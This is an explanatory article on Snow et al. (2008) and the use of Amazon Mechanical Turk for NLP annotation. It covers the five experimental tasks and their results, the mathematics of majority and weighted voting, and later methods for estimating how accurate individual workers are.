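# Snow et al. (2008) and the use of Amazon Mechanical Turk to label language data

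## Labelling language data before 2008, and what Mechanical Turk offered

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online market, open from 2005 to 2026, where people did small tasks for small payments. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to analyse or produce human language, used it for annotation. Annotation means attaching a label or score to a piece of text, such as marking the emotion a headline expresses. Much of the field depended on labels from experts, which were slow and expensive to produce. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested whether untrained people hired on Mechanical Turk could label text as well as experts, and found that the combined labels of a few workers often matched one expert's.

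### What expert labels cost

During the 1990s, much of NLP turned to systems that learn from examples. People labelled a body of text, called a corpus, and a program learned which features of the text went with which labels. Researchers then tested the program on labelled text that had not been used to train it. For example, "up" is a preposition in "run up a hill" but part of the verb in "run up a bill". A program trained on many correctly labelled sentences of both kinds can learn to tell them apart by the nearby words.

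More labelled examples generally improved accuracy. In *Getting Serious about Word Sense Disambiguation*, Hwee Tou Ng used 192,800 occurrences of 191 common, ambiguous words, each hand-labelled with its dictionary sense, and found that accuracy was still rising when all the examples had been used. (Andrew Ng, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, is a different person.) A program with broad coverage of English would need about 1,000 labelled examples for each of about 3,200 words. One person could label about 200,000 occurrences a year, so labelling them all would take 16 person-years.

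The most widely used corpus of English with labelled grammar was the Penn Treebank, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania began in 1989. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus et al., 1993) describes the project's first three years. In that time the team labelled over 4.5 million words with their parts of speech and marked the sentence structure for more than half of them. Software made a first guess and people corrected it. The team chose this method after an experiment with four annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, who first practised for 21 hours. Labelling 1,000 words from scratch took them 44 minutes on average, and correcting the software's guesses took 20.

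Parts of speech were easier to label than sentence structure. After a month's practice, annotators could correct the part-of-speech labels on more than 3,000 words an hour. Sentence structure took them months to learn, and the team estimated a rate of 750 words an hour. At that speed, five part-time annotators working three hours a day could label about 2.5 million words a year, if each sentence was corrected once and no second annotator checked it.

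Marcus and the co-authors gave no overall price, but *The Prague Dependency Treebank*, by Böhmová, Hajič and colleagues, put the cost of the first version of a similar Czech corpus at about $600,000 over five years, with 22 people involved at one time or another. The corpus covered about 1.8 million words and punctuation marks, at roughly 33 cents each, with two layers of analysis for most of them. Seven undergraduates in computer science or linguistics annotated the word forms. Two of them labelled each text independently, and the seventh student settled all the differences. In practice, "expert annotation" often meant this sort of arrangement, in which trained people followed written rules and their work was checked.

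### Gold standards and agreement

Such a process produces a gold standard, a set of expert labels that researchers treat as correct and use to score other labels or systems. *Creating and Exploiting Annotated Corpora* (Vidová Hladká, 2019) describes the usual way to check its quality. Several experts annotate the same text independently, and the project measures how closely their labels match, which is called inter-annotator agreement.

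Suppose two linguists read ten sentences containing the word "bank" and label each one "money" or "river". They give the same label to nine, so their agreement is 90%. They discuss the tenth and settle on "river", and the ten final labels become the gold standard. They can now score another person or a program against it. A student who matches eight of the ten labels has an accuracy of 80%.

Exact matches are a poor measure of agreement for ratings on a scale. If one annotator rates the fear in three headlines at 10, 40 and 80, and another rates it at 30, 60 and 100, they never give the same number, yet they order and space the headlines identically. For ratings, researchers therefore often use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and for these two annotators it is 1.

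The Penn team measured annotators' agreement separately from their accuracy. When correcting the software's output, pairs of annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words, and each annotator was wrong on about 4% when compared with a carefully checked benchmark. When they labelled from scratch, the figures were 7.2% and 5.4%. A good part of the disagreement in the correcting task came from one text full of a placeholder symbol for chemical and other formulas. The guidelines did not cover this symbol, and annotators labelled it differently. In Prague, the two students labelling a text differed on about 4.9% of items, and Böhmová and colleagues attributed nearly all of this to slips. A gold standard therefore contains some errors and some rulings on doubtful cases, so a person who departs from it is not always mistaken.

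### How Mechanical Turk worked

Irani's *From Crowd Labor to Cloud Labor* traces Mechanical Turk to Amazon's need to find the many duplicate product pages on its website, a task its engineers had concluded software could not do. Instead of hiring temporary staff, they built a site that paid people per product to check for duplicates from their own computers. Amazon (2005) announced a public version on 2 November 2005, under the slogan "Artificial Artificial Intelligence". It let a computer program send a question to a person and use the answer to continue. The name Mechanical Turk comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. The commercial reasoning, according to an article in the programmers' magazine ACM Queue, was that firms often scrapped projects that needed many people's judgement, because assembling and managing those people cost more than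 the work was worth.

A researcher who wanted labels for 500 sentences in 2008 would have gone about it roughly as follows. The researcher, as requester, opened an Amazon account and put the sentences into web forms, say ten to a form. Each form was a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, the unit of work on the site. The requester then set a price per HIT and the number of different accounts that should complete each one. With 50 HITs, five workers on each and two cents a time, the bill came to $5 before Amazon's commission, for 2,500 labels. (What such prices meant for the workers became a dispute of its own.)

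The requester could also limit who took part, for instance to workers who had passed a short test or had a minimum share of their earlier work accepted. Workers browsed the available HITs and picked what they liked, so a worker might do anywhere from one form to all fifty. The requester then approved or rejected the answers and could pay a bonus for good work.

According to Irani, writing about six years after Mechanical Turk launched, requesters could reject work at their own discretion and keep it without paying, and Amazon did not settle disputes. Rejections also lowered a worker's approval rate, which shut that worker out of other jobs.

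Requesters on Mechanical Turk knew much less about their workers than their counterparts in Philadelphia and Prague did. They saw only an ID code for each worker. Nobody had interviewed the workers or given them 21 hours of practice, and requesters could judge them only by an approval rate, a test and their answers. Requesters could not even be sure how many people had answered. The system guaranteed answers from five different accounts, but Snow and colleagues pointed out that one person could break the user agreement and run several.

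### Why several weak labels can beat one

Aggregation, which combines several people's labels for an item into one, made such labour usable, at least in principle. Suppose each worker picks the right one of two labels 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, so one worker's error makes another's no more likely. The majority label from three workers is right when at least two of them are right. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

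Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, gave the general formula. For 2N + 1 workers who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

q = Σ C(2N+1, i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1−p)^i, summed over i from 0 to N,

where i is the number of wrong answers and C(2N+1, i) counts the ways to choose which workers give them. The first three columns of figures below follow from it.

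| Workers per item | Each right 60% | Each right 70% | Each right 90% | Each right 70%, but all wrong together on a fifth of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 78.4% | 97.2% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 83.7% | 99.1% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 90.1% | 99.9% | 79.8% |

Three workers are nearly enough if each is right 90% of the time. If workers guess at random, their majority is right 50% of the time, however many of them vote. If they are usually wrong, voting makes the result worse. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. A majority can also be less accurate than its best member. Three workers with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% produce a correct majority 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best of them is right alone. A requester who can find out which workers are more accurate therefore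 has a reason to give their votes more weight.

The last column drops the assumption that workers err independently. It assumes that a fifth of the items contain an ambiguous instruction or a misleading phrase that leads every worker to the same wrong answer. On the rest, workers are right 87.5% of the time and err independently. Each worker is still right on 70% of all items, so a spot check of individuals would find nothing unusual. But a majority vote of nine workers is right on 79.8% of items instead of 90.1%, and adding more workers cannot raise that above 80%. One person voting through several accounts does similar damage, because the requester pays for several labels that reflect only one opinion.

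Sheng and colleagues simulated their workers by flipping known labels at random, which makes errors independent by construction, and they warned that real labellers would probably make correlated mistakes. Measuring that correlation requires data from real people doing real tasks, and their votes alone are not enough. Irani quotes Peter Cohen, a director at Amazon, describing accuracy on Mechanical Turk as "the most plural judgement". By that definition, a mistake that most workers share counts as the truth. To catch it, someone has to compare the majority's labels with a gold standard that comes from outside the vote.

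A requester with money left can buy another label for an old item or a first label for a new one. Sheng and colleagues worked out when each does more to improve a classifier, a program that assigns labels. On a data set about mushrooms, extra labels for old items helped more when labels were right 60% of the time and there were already 100 items, but new items helped more when labels were right 80% of the time and there were only 50. Repeated labelling looked better still when the items themselves cost money. When an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per item beat buying one on eleven of twelve data sets and tied on the other.

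Choosing which items to label again also helped. One effective rule combined an estimate of the uncertainty remaining after the workers' votes with the classifier's own uncertainty. When labels were right 60% of the time, this rule achieved an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every item was relabelled equally. The more obvious rule of relabelling items on which workers disagreed did badly in the long run, because it spent most of its labels on a few contested items and never revisited those where the first few workers had all made the same mistake.

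### Volunteers, early experiments and the 2008 authors

Researchers had already tried to get labels from non-experts, at first without paying them. In the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish presented in 2004, two players saw the same image and tried to guess the words the other would type, and each match became a label. Vidová Hladká cites a count of 200,000 players and more than 50 million labels by July 2008. Text suits games less well because a passage takes longer to absorb than a picture. The Open Mind Initiative, which dates from 1999, asked volunteers on the web to label word senses and everyday relations between words, and tried to keep them by making the work fun.

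Mechanical Turk motivated people with money rather than fun. Snow and colleagues list several earlier experiments with it. In 2007, Qi Su and co-workers had workers match hotel names and pick out details such as product brands, and found high accuracy against a gold standard. In 2008, Aniket Kittur and co-workers compared workers' ratings of Wikipedia articles with experts' ratings, and found that they needed validation tests to get good results. Other groups used workers' labels without testing them. One collected paraphrases of 250 compound nouns and treated them as the gold standard, with no expert paraphrases for comparison. None of the listed studies had checked workers on a range of language tasks that already had expert labels, which Snow and colleagues set out to do.

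Three of the paper's four authors were at Stanford University, Rion Snow and Andrew Ng in computer science and Daniel Jurafsky in linguistics. The fourth, Brendan O'Connor, worked for Dolores Labs, a San Francisco startup that sold work done through Mechanical Turk. Its jobs included sorting documents for the online publisher Scribd and marking posts on stock message boards as "buy", "hold" or "sell", according to the blog Boing Boing. The company later became CrowdFlower and, in February 2018, Figure Eight. Global Venturing reported that the data firm Appen then agreed to pay $175 million for it, plus up to $125 million depending on its results in 2019. Appen completed the purchase on 2 April 2019 (Appen, 2019).

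Dolores Labs also supported the study. The authors thank the company and Lukas Biewald, whom Appen names as a co-founder of Dolores Labs. Because the company sold Mechanical Turk labour, it stood to gain from a finding that the labour was good. The authors disclosed the connection and posted online the full design of each task and all the labels they collected, so anyone could recompute the result.

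## The 2008 experiments: five tasks, their results and what they showed

Snow and colleagues chose five tasks for which expert labels already existed, collected ten labels for each of the same items on Mechanical Turk, and measured how closely the workers' labels matched the experts'. Workers could answer only by picking from a short list or typing a number within a fixed range. Snow and colleagues kept the instructions brief and gave examples of the possible answers where they could. They also looked for tasks that untrained people would find natural and easy to learn, so the results provide little evidence about harder tasks.

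| Task | Items | Labels | Ten workers combined | Comparison | Cost | Hours until last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | 100 headlines, 7 ratings each | 7,000 | correlation 0.694 | 0.603 (one expert) | $2.00 | 5.9 |
| Word similarity | 30 word pairs | 300 | correlation 0.952 | 0.958 (ten people in an earlier study) | $0.20 | 0.2 |
| Textual entailment | 800 sentence pairs | 8,000 | 89.7% correct | 91% and 96% (experts) | $8.00 | 89.3 |
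| Event order | 462 verb pairs | 4,620 | 94% correct | none | $13.86 | 39.9 |
| Senses of "president" | 177 passages | 1,770 | 99.4% correct | 98% (best program) | $1.76 | 8.6 |
| Total | | 21,690 | | | $25.82 | 143.9 |

### Emotion in headlines

The headlines came from a 2007 contest for programs that detect emotion in text, which Strapparava and Mihalcea organised and described in *SemEval-2007 Task 14* (2007). They had six people rate 1,000 headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and from −100 to 100 for valence, meaning how negative or positive a headline was overall. The organisers encouraged the raters to follow their "first intuition" and never called them experts. The 2008 paper reused 100 consecutive headlines from the set and called the six raters "experts".

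Snow and colleagues measured how well a single expert did by correlating each of the six experts' ratings with the average of the other five, then averaging the six results. They also scored workers against averages of five experts, first individually and then by averaging the ratings of two to ten workers.

| Rating | One worker | One expert | Ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert | Two experts (estimate) |
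|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.444 | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Disgust | 0.537 | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Fear | 0.418 | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 | 0.80 |
| Joy | 0.340 | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Sadness | 0.563 | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Surprise | 0.201 | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 | 0.57 |
| Valence | 0.530 | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.603 | 0.694 | 4 | 0.70 |

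A single worker did worse than a single expert on every rating. Averaged across the ratings, four workers together reached a correlation of 0.613, just above the single expert's 0.603. This is the paper's best-known result, but the number of workers needed to match an expert varied widely. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine, and even ten could not match one expert on fear.

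The comparison also favours the workers, because only their ratings were averaged, which cancels out individual quirks. A fairer comparison would be between ten workers and several experts, but Snow et al. did not report one. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate from their figures, assuming that any two experts agree equally well. If the correlation between any two experts is r, one expert's correlation with the average of five others is r / √((1 + 4r)/5), and averaging two experts multiplies it by √(2/(1 + r)). For anger, one expert's 0.459 implies an r of about 0.31, so two experts would reach about 0.57. Across all seven ratings, the mean correlation for two experts would be about 0.70, roughly the same as for ten workers.

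The paper gives the experts' average agreement with one another as 0.580 in one table and 0.603 in another. The seven ratings average 0.602, which matches the second figure to within rounding. The first is a misprint and seems to have been swapped with a neighbouring entry. This affects Snow et al.'s argument that adding workers' ratings to the pool improved the gold standard, because an expert agreed better with the mixed pool than with the other experts alone. The printed averages rise from 0.580 to 0.607, but the corrected rise is from 0.603 to 0.607, and agreement fell for fear, joy and surprise.

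### Word similarity and the word "president"

For word similarity, workers rated 30 word pairs on a scale of 0 to 10. The pairs ranged from near-synonyms such as "boy" and "lad" to unrelated words such as "noon" and "string". The gold standard came from ratings that George Miller and Walter Charles had collected from 38 people in 1991. The average ratings of ten workers had a correlation of 0.952 with the gold standard, close to the 0.958 that Philip Resnik got when he repeated the exercise with ten people in 1999. The task therefore compared two groups of ordinary raters and showed that people recruited anonymously for two cents each gave much the same answers as people recruited for a study.

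In the word-sense task, workers read a passage containing "president" and chose between the head of a company or other organisation, the head of a country other than the United States, and the President of the United States. The workers' majority choice matched the gold standard on 176 of 177 passages. The remaining passage began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and the experts had labelled him the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed. After Snow et al. corrected the label, the majority's score was 100%.

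The error in the gold standard shows that a large number of cheap labels can expose a mistake in a few expensive ones. The workers' score is less impressive, because programs already did extremely well on this problem and few people would need to buy labels for it. Snow et al. had no expert agreement figure for this word, so they compared the workers with the best program from a 2007 contest, which was right 98% of the time. The experiment did not test how well workers would do on words with more, and finer, senses, which other researchers studied later.

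### Textual entailment and event order

Textual entailment is the task of judging whether one sentence can be inferred from another. "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that a government plans to raise oil prices. The task was hard for programs at the time. In the contest that produced the sentence pairs, most entries scored between 50% and 60%, when guessing would score 50%, according to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005).

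The workers' majority was right on 89.7% of pairs. Snow et al. say they collected labels for all 800 pairs and, a few lines later, for 100. The larger number is correct. They paid for 8,000 labels, and *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) recomputed the majority vote from the released data and found it wrong on 10.31% of 800 pairs, which matches the 89.7% above.

The workers disagreed with the gold standard about twice as often as experts did, on roughly 82 of the 800 pairs compared with 40. The expert figure comes from *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), which reports that two researchers who independently judged all 800 pairs agreed with the gold standard on 95%. Snow and colleagues instead compared the workers with expert agreement of 91% and 96%, which makes the workers look close to the bottom of the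 experts' range. The 91% is less suitable because it came from a sample of practice pairs that the workers never saw.

The pairs were also easier than a random selection would have been. One person wrote and labelled each pair, and a second person judged it independently. The organisers threw out the 20% on which the two disagreed, then another 13% that looked controversial, so workers saw only the remaining pairs.

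Some of the workers' "errors" may have come from their instructions. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010) point out in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset* that the original annotators could use common background knowledge and accept a conclusion that was very probable. Workers were told to assume nothing about the situation beyond the text. In one example, the text reported that Sirhan shot Kennedy, and the question was whether "Sirhan killed Kennedy" followed from it. The experts marked that it did, but workers were split. A worker who followed the instructions closely had good reason to answer no, because people can survive shootings.

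Beigman Klebanov and Beigman repeated the task with the same instructions, but paid half a cent per label instead of a tenth of a cent and admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. They collected two sets of ten labels per pair, and the majority label was right for 92.5% of pairs in one set and 90.8% in the other. The higher pay, the entry requirement or a difference in who happened to be working may have helped, but Beigman Klebanov and Beigman did not claim to know which. They also estimated that workers were close to guessing at random on about a fifth of the pairs, and asking more people does little for such pairs.

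The released data also allow a check on the assumption that workers err independently. The average worker was wrong on 15.87% of entailment pairs, according to *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*. If every worker had that error rate and erred independently, a majority vote of ten workers, with ties broken at random, would be right on 99.3% of pairs. The majority vote was actually right on 89.7%. Differences in accuracy between workers cannot easily explain so large a gap, since even ten workers who were each right only 75% of the time would reach 95% if they erred independently. Many of the mistakes must have fallen on the same pairs, whether because the pairs were difficult, the instructions differed from the experts' or the gold standard was wrong.

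The event-ordering task shows the same pattern. Workers saw two verbs highlighted in a passage and chose which event happened first. In a witness's account of a plane explosion, for example, the plane "blew" up before people "saw" two fireballs. The combined answers of ten workers were right 94% of the time. If workers had made errors independently at their average rate of 16.3%, the combined answers would have been right about 99% of the time.

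No expert figure is comparable with the 94%, because Snow and colleagues simplified the task. Their source was TimeBank, a corpus of news in which experts had marked how events relate in time. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *TimeBank 1.2 Documentation*, five annotators with backgrounds in linguistics did the first phase of that work and helped to design the labelling scheme. They chose among fourteen relations, such as "during" and "includes", for events expressed by nouns as well as verbs, and their agreement was 77%. Snow and colleagues kept only the verb pairs that experts had labelled strictly "before" or strictly "after", so the workers never had to recognise overlapping events.

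### What the $25.82 bought

Snow et al. used the headline task to estimate the price of expert-quality labels. They had paid $2.00 for 7,000 ratings, or 3,500 per dollar. On average, four workers matched one expert, so they divided by four to get "at least 875 expert-equivalent labels" per dollar. This rate is based on an average over seven kinds of rating. It would be 389 for surprise, which took nine workers, and it does not hold for fear, where even ten workers did not match one expert. It also does not apply to the other four tasks, where labels cost between 0.07 and 0.3 cents each before adjusting for quality.

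The paper concludes that this kind of labelling costs a fraction of the usual amount, but it gives no price for expert labels on any of the five tasks. The conclusion is easy to believe given what projects such as the Prague treebank cost, but the size of the saving is unknown. The $25.82 leaves out the researchers' own time. It probably leaves out Amazon's commission too, since the $0.20 for word similarity is exactly what ten workers received at two cents each.

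The 143.9 hours is the sum of the waiting times for the five tasks, each measured from when the authors posted the task to when the last worker finished. All ten workers finished the word-similarity task within 11 minutes, while the entailment task took more than three and a half days. The total includes hours when nobody was working and hours when several people were working at once, so it cannot be used to calculate an hourly wage.

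### Giving better workers more weight

A plain majority vote gives every worker's answer equal weight, but accuracy varied widely among workers on the entailment task. Many labeled the minimum of 20 pairs, while a few labeled hundreds. A careless worker who labels hundreds of items can introduce many errors. Snow and colleagues therefore built a worker model for each person, which describes how often that worker gives each answer for each possible true label. They estimated these rates by comparing the worker's answers with gold labels.

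Bayes' rule turns the rates into votes. Suppose the true label is either Y (yes) or N (no). The rule gives the probability of each, given all the workers' answers:

P(Y | answers) = P(answers | Y) · P(Y) / P(answers)

P(N | answers) = P(answers | N) · P(N) / P(answers)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(answers), which is the same in both. If workers answer independently once the true label is fixed, the probability of all their answers is the product of the probabilities of each one. Writing y₁, y₂ and so on for the individual answers, the odds of yes against no are then

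P(Y | answers) / P(N | answers) = [P(Y) / P(N)] × [P(y₁ | Y) / P(y₁ | N)] × [P(y₂ | Y) / P(y₂ | N)] × …

Each worker contributes one ratio to the product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each worker in effect casts a vote whose size is the logarithm of their ratio.

For example, one worker who is right 90% of the time might say yes, while two who are each right 60% of the time say no. If yes and no are equally likely at the outset, the first worker's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the other two answers each multiply them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds of yes are then 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, although a majority vote would have chosen no. An answer from a worker who is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so it has no effect. A yes from a worker who is right 40% of the time is evidence for no.

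Snow et al.'s version keeps separate rates for the two true labels, which helps with workers who favor one answer. For example, if a worker says yes to 95% of true inferences and 60% of false ones, a yes multiplies the odds that an inference is true by only about 1.6. A no from this worker is rarer and more informative, because it is eight times as likely when the inference is false (40%) as when it is true (5%).

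Many workers had answered only 20 items, so their rates were uncertain. A worker who got all ten true inferences right would seem incapable of missing one, and a single no from that worker would outweigh everyone else's answers. To prevent this, Snow et al. added one imaginary answer of each kind to every count, which lowers this worker's estimated rate from 10 out of 10 to 11 out of 12.

Across groups of two to ten workers, weighted voting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on entailment and 3.4 on event order. A similar correction to the headline ratings adjusted for each worker's tendency to score high or low and for how erratic their scores were, but it added only about 0.6%. The word-sense task had no room for improvement.

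The authors describe the method as needing a small amount of expert-labelled data, but they did not test it that way. They divided the items into 20 groups, fitted the worker models on 19 and scored the result on the one left out, rotating until every group had served as the test. Each model thus had access to gold labels for 95% of the items, or 760 of the 800 entailment pairs. A requester who already had those labels would need workers for only the last 40. The experiment does show that differences between workers are worth correcting. It leaves open how much of the gain would survive with, say, 50 gold labels. (Other methods estimate workers' accuracy with no gold labels at all.)

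### Training a program on workers' labels

Researchers usually want labels to train a program, so Snow et al. also tested whether workers' labels were good enough for that. They used the 100 headlines for training and the other 900 from the contest for testing. Their very simple program gave each word the average score of the training headlines that contained it, then gave a new headline the average score of the words it recognised. If "crash" appeared in two training headlines with fear ratings of 60 and 80, its fear score would be 70.

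The authors trained one version on each expert's ratings and tested it against the average of the other five experts. They tested versions trained on workers' ratings against the same averages. Across the seven ratings, the mean correlation was 0.122 with one expert's labels, 0.137 with one set of workers' labels and 0.191 with ten sets averaged. One set of workers' labels beat one expert's on five of the seven ratings, including fear, even though a single worker had agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another. Joy was the only rating on which ten sets of workers' labels did not beat one expert's, with 0.125 against 0.130. The paper lists two sets as enough to beat an expert on valence, but the figures beside that entry are 0.146 for the workers and 0.159 for the expert.

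Snow et al. suggested that worse labels trained a better program because a single "set" of workers' labels combined ratings from different people, who had rated different headlines. If one expert reads anger into every mention of the police, a program trained on that expert's ratings learns to do the same. In a mixed set, one person's habits affect only some of the headlines. This hypothesis is plausible, but Snow et al. did not report testing it by mixing the six experts' ratings in the same way. Without that test, the result doesn't show whether the benefit came from using workers or from using several people.

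All these correlations are low. The scores that Strapparava and Mihalcea published give an average across the seven ratings of about 0.27 for the contest entry on which Snow and colleagues modelled their program, and about 0.30 for a system of hand-written rules. The makers of the contest entry had labelled another 1,000 headlines to train it. The gap between 0.122 and 0.137 is small by comparison, and Snow and colleagues gave no margin of error for it. The rise to 0.191 with ten sets, which cost $2.00, is more convincing.

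## 2009 to 2014: the field adopts Mechanical Turk, and the first objections

Amazon was soon using the 2008 study to advertise Mechanical Turk. Jeff Barr, in a 2009 post on the Amazon Web Services blog titled *New Mechanical Turk Resource Center*, pointed prospective customers to interviews with existing ones. In one, the shopping-data firm Channel Intelligence said that workers had sorted 73,000 products in four days, and put its saving at 85%. Rion Snow, then a doctoral student at Stanford, gave another. He said that a single worker would not do nearly as well as a linguist or graduate student, but that the labeling of ten workers, averaged or put to a vote, was "better than that of expert annotators".

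Snow et al. (2008) supports a narrower claim. Ten workers together did better than a single expert on most of the headline ratings but worse than the experts on textual entailment. The other three tasks had no expert score for comparison.

Other researchers were already trying the method on harder tasks. In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) used it to judge machine translation. Computational linguists had ranked the output of 11 German-to-English systems for a 2008 contest, comparing five translations of a sentence at a time. Callison-Burch put 200 of the same comparisons on Mechanical Turk, had five workers rank each one, and paid them $9.75 in total. The workers did not need to know German, because each comparison included a professional translation for reference.

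For each pair of translations, Callison-Burch checked whether the workers and the experts made the same choice: first better, second better, or a tie. Guessing would produce 33% agreement, and the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. A single worker agreed with the experts 41% of the time, and the combined rankings of five workers agreed with them 53% of the time. Giving better workers more weight raised this to about 58%, matching the experts' agreement with one another. Weighting helped partly because the busiest worker, who completed 190 of the 200 screens, did about as well as someone clicking at random.

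Callison-Burch calculated the weights in two ways. One compared each worker's first ten judgements with the experts', and the other used only how often the worker agreed with other workers. The two methods worked equally well, so on this task a requester could find careless workers without gold labels.

Callison-Burch also paid workers ten cents a sentence to write translations. Many pasted in the output of a translation program, which the instructions forbade, so he paid a second group of workers to identify those who had done this. The remaining translations from Spanish, German and Chinese scored within the normal range for professionals on Bleu, an automatic measure of overlap with reference translations. Those from French and Urdu scored well below that range.

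In 2010 Callison-Burch and Mark Dredze ran a workshop on Mechanical Turk at NAACL, a major NLP conference. *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Callison-Burch and Dredze, 2010) reports that Amazon paid for 35 credits of $100 each. The teams that won them had ten days to run an experiment and had to release their data. The organisers accepted 24 papers from these teams and ten others. One team collected handwritten shopping lists in Arabic and Spanish, and another had workers read Wikipedia articles aloud. A third asked workers to write both true statements and unsupported ones about 600 passages, an early case of workers writing a dataset instead of labelling one.

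Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, measured how far the practice had spread. In November 2010 they searched the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, and found 124 papers that mentioned Mechanical Turk, 86 of which had used it. Thirty-five of the 86 came from the workshop, so Amazon's credits had helped produce a good part of the total. The search also missed some papers that had used Mechanical Turk. Fort and colleagues knew of one whose authors had mentioned it only in their conference talk.

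### Estimating workers' accuracy without gold labels

Snow and colleagues had used gold labels to decide how much weight to give each worker's vote, but a requester who is buying labels usually has few or no gold labels. Callison-Burch's second set of weights avoided this problem by comparing workers with one another. Statisticians already had a more thorough way to do this. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene devised it in 1979 to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers.

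1. Guess the labels. If seven of ten workers say yes to an item, start by giving yes a probability of 70%.
2. Estimate each worker's errors. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often the worker gave each answer for each true label. An item that is 70% likely to be a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes item and 0.3 of a no item.
3. Re-estimate the labels. Use the new error rates to weight the votes by Bayes' rule, as Snow and colleagues did with rates from gold labels.
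4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Write Pᵢ(k) for the current probability that item i has true label k, and θₘ(j | k) for the rate at which worker m answers j when the truth is k. The two repeated steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out for use with language models as annotators, are then

θₘ(j | k) = [sum of Pᵢ(k) over the items that m labelled j] / [sum of Pᵢ(k) over all the items that m labelled]

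Pᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(answer of worker 1 | k) × θ₂(answer of worker 2 | k) × …

Here πₖ is the overall share of items with label k, which is the average of Pᵢ(k) across items. The sign ∝ means the results for all labels are scaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose five workers label 100 items, and that A and B each match the majority on 90 of them while C, D and E each match it on 60. On one item A and B say yes and the other three say no. If yes and no are equally common, the odds of yes are 9 × 9 × (2/3)³, or 24 to 1, so the method labels the item yes despite the majority. If there are five such items, changing all of them to yes raises A and B's estimated accuracy to 95% and lowers the others' to 55%, which gives A and B even more influence in the next round.

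The same feedback can also reinforce a mistake. Dawid and Skene assumed that workers err independently given the true label. If most workers misread an instruction in the same way, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy and lowers that of the few who read it correctly.

The 2008 labels became a standard test for methods of this kind because they came with ten answers per item, a record of who gave each answer, and expert labels to check results against. Bob Carpenter used the entailment labels in an unpublished 2008 manuscript, and *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) used all three sets with categorical labels. The MACE program assumes that a worker either gives the right answer or ignores the item and answers out of habit, for example by always picking the first option, and it estimates how often each worker does each. *Comparing Bayesian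 Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models on the same three sets and on labels from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what the expressions in a text refer to.

| Method | What may vary | Entailment, 2008 | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | nothing | 90% | 88% |
| Single error pattern | nothing between workers | 89% | 87% |
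| Item difficulty | items | 89% | not run |
| Dawid–Skene | workers | 92% | 94% |
| Dawid–Skene, with workers pulled towards the group average | workers | 93% | 89% |
| MACE | workers | 93% | 93% |
| Skill and difficulty | workers and items | 93% | not run |

On entailment, the models that allowed for differences between workers scored two or three percentage points higher than a majority vote. Dawid–Skene's lead was statistically significant by the usual test, but not by a stricter one that corrects for the number of comparisons. Every method, including majority vote, scored about 94% on event order and about 99% on the senses of "president". The gains were larger on Phrase Detectives, where a few good players and many poor ones had supplied the labels.

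Snow and colleagues gained an average of four points on entailment by using gold labels for 95% of the items. Their figure is not directly comparable with those for the later models, because it is an average over groups of two to ten workers and the later models used all ten. Even so, it seems a requester could get much of the benefit without gold labels.

The models also estimate a confidence score for each label. When Hovy and colleagues left out the quarter of entailment items with the lowest scores, MACE's accuracy rose from 93% to 98%. A requester could send that quarter to an expert and accept the workers' labels for the others.

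Beigman Klebanov and Beigman had reached a similar view of the entailment data. They repeated the task and modeled each label as the toss of a weighted coin. A model with two kinds of item, true inferences and false ones, did not fit the votes, even when it let workers differ in skill, but a model with three kinds did. Workers said yes about 89% of the time to one group and 20% of the time to another, and split almost evenly on the remaining 159 of the 800 pairs. In one of those 159 pairs, the text reported that a student named Seiler had gone missing and turned up four days later, and the question was whether "abducted" Seiler had been found.

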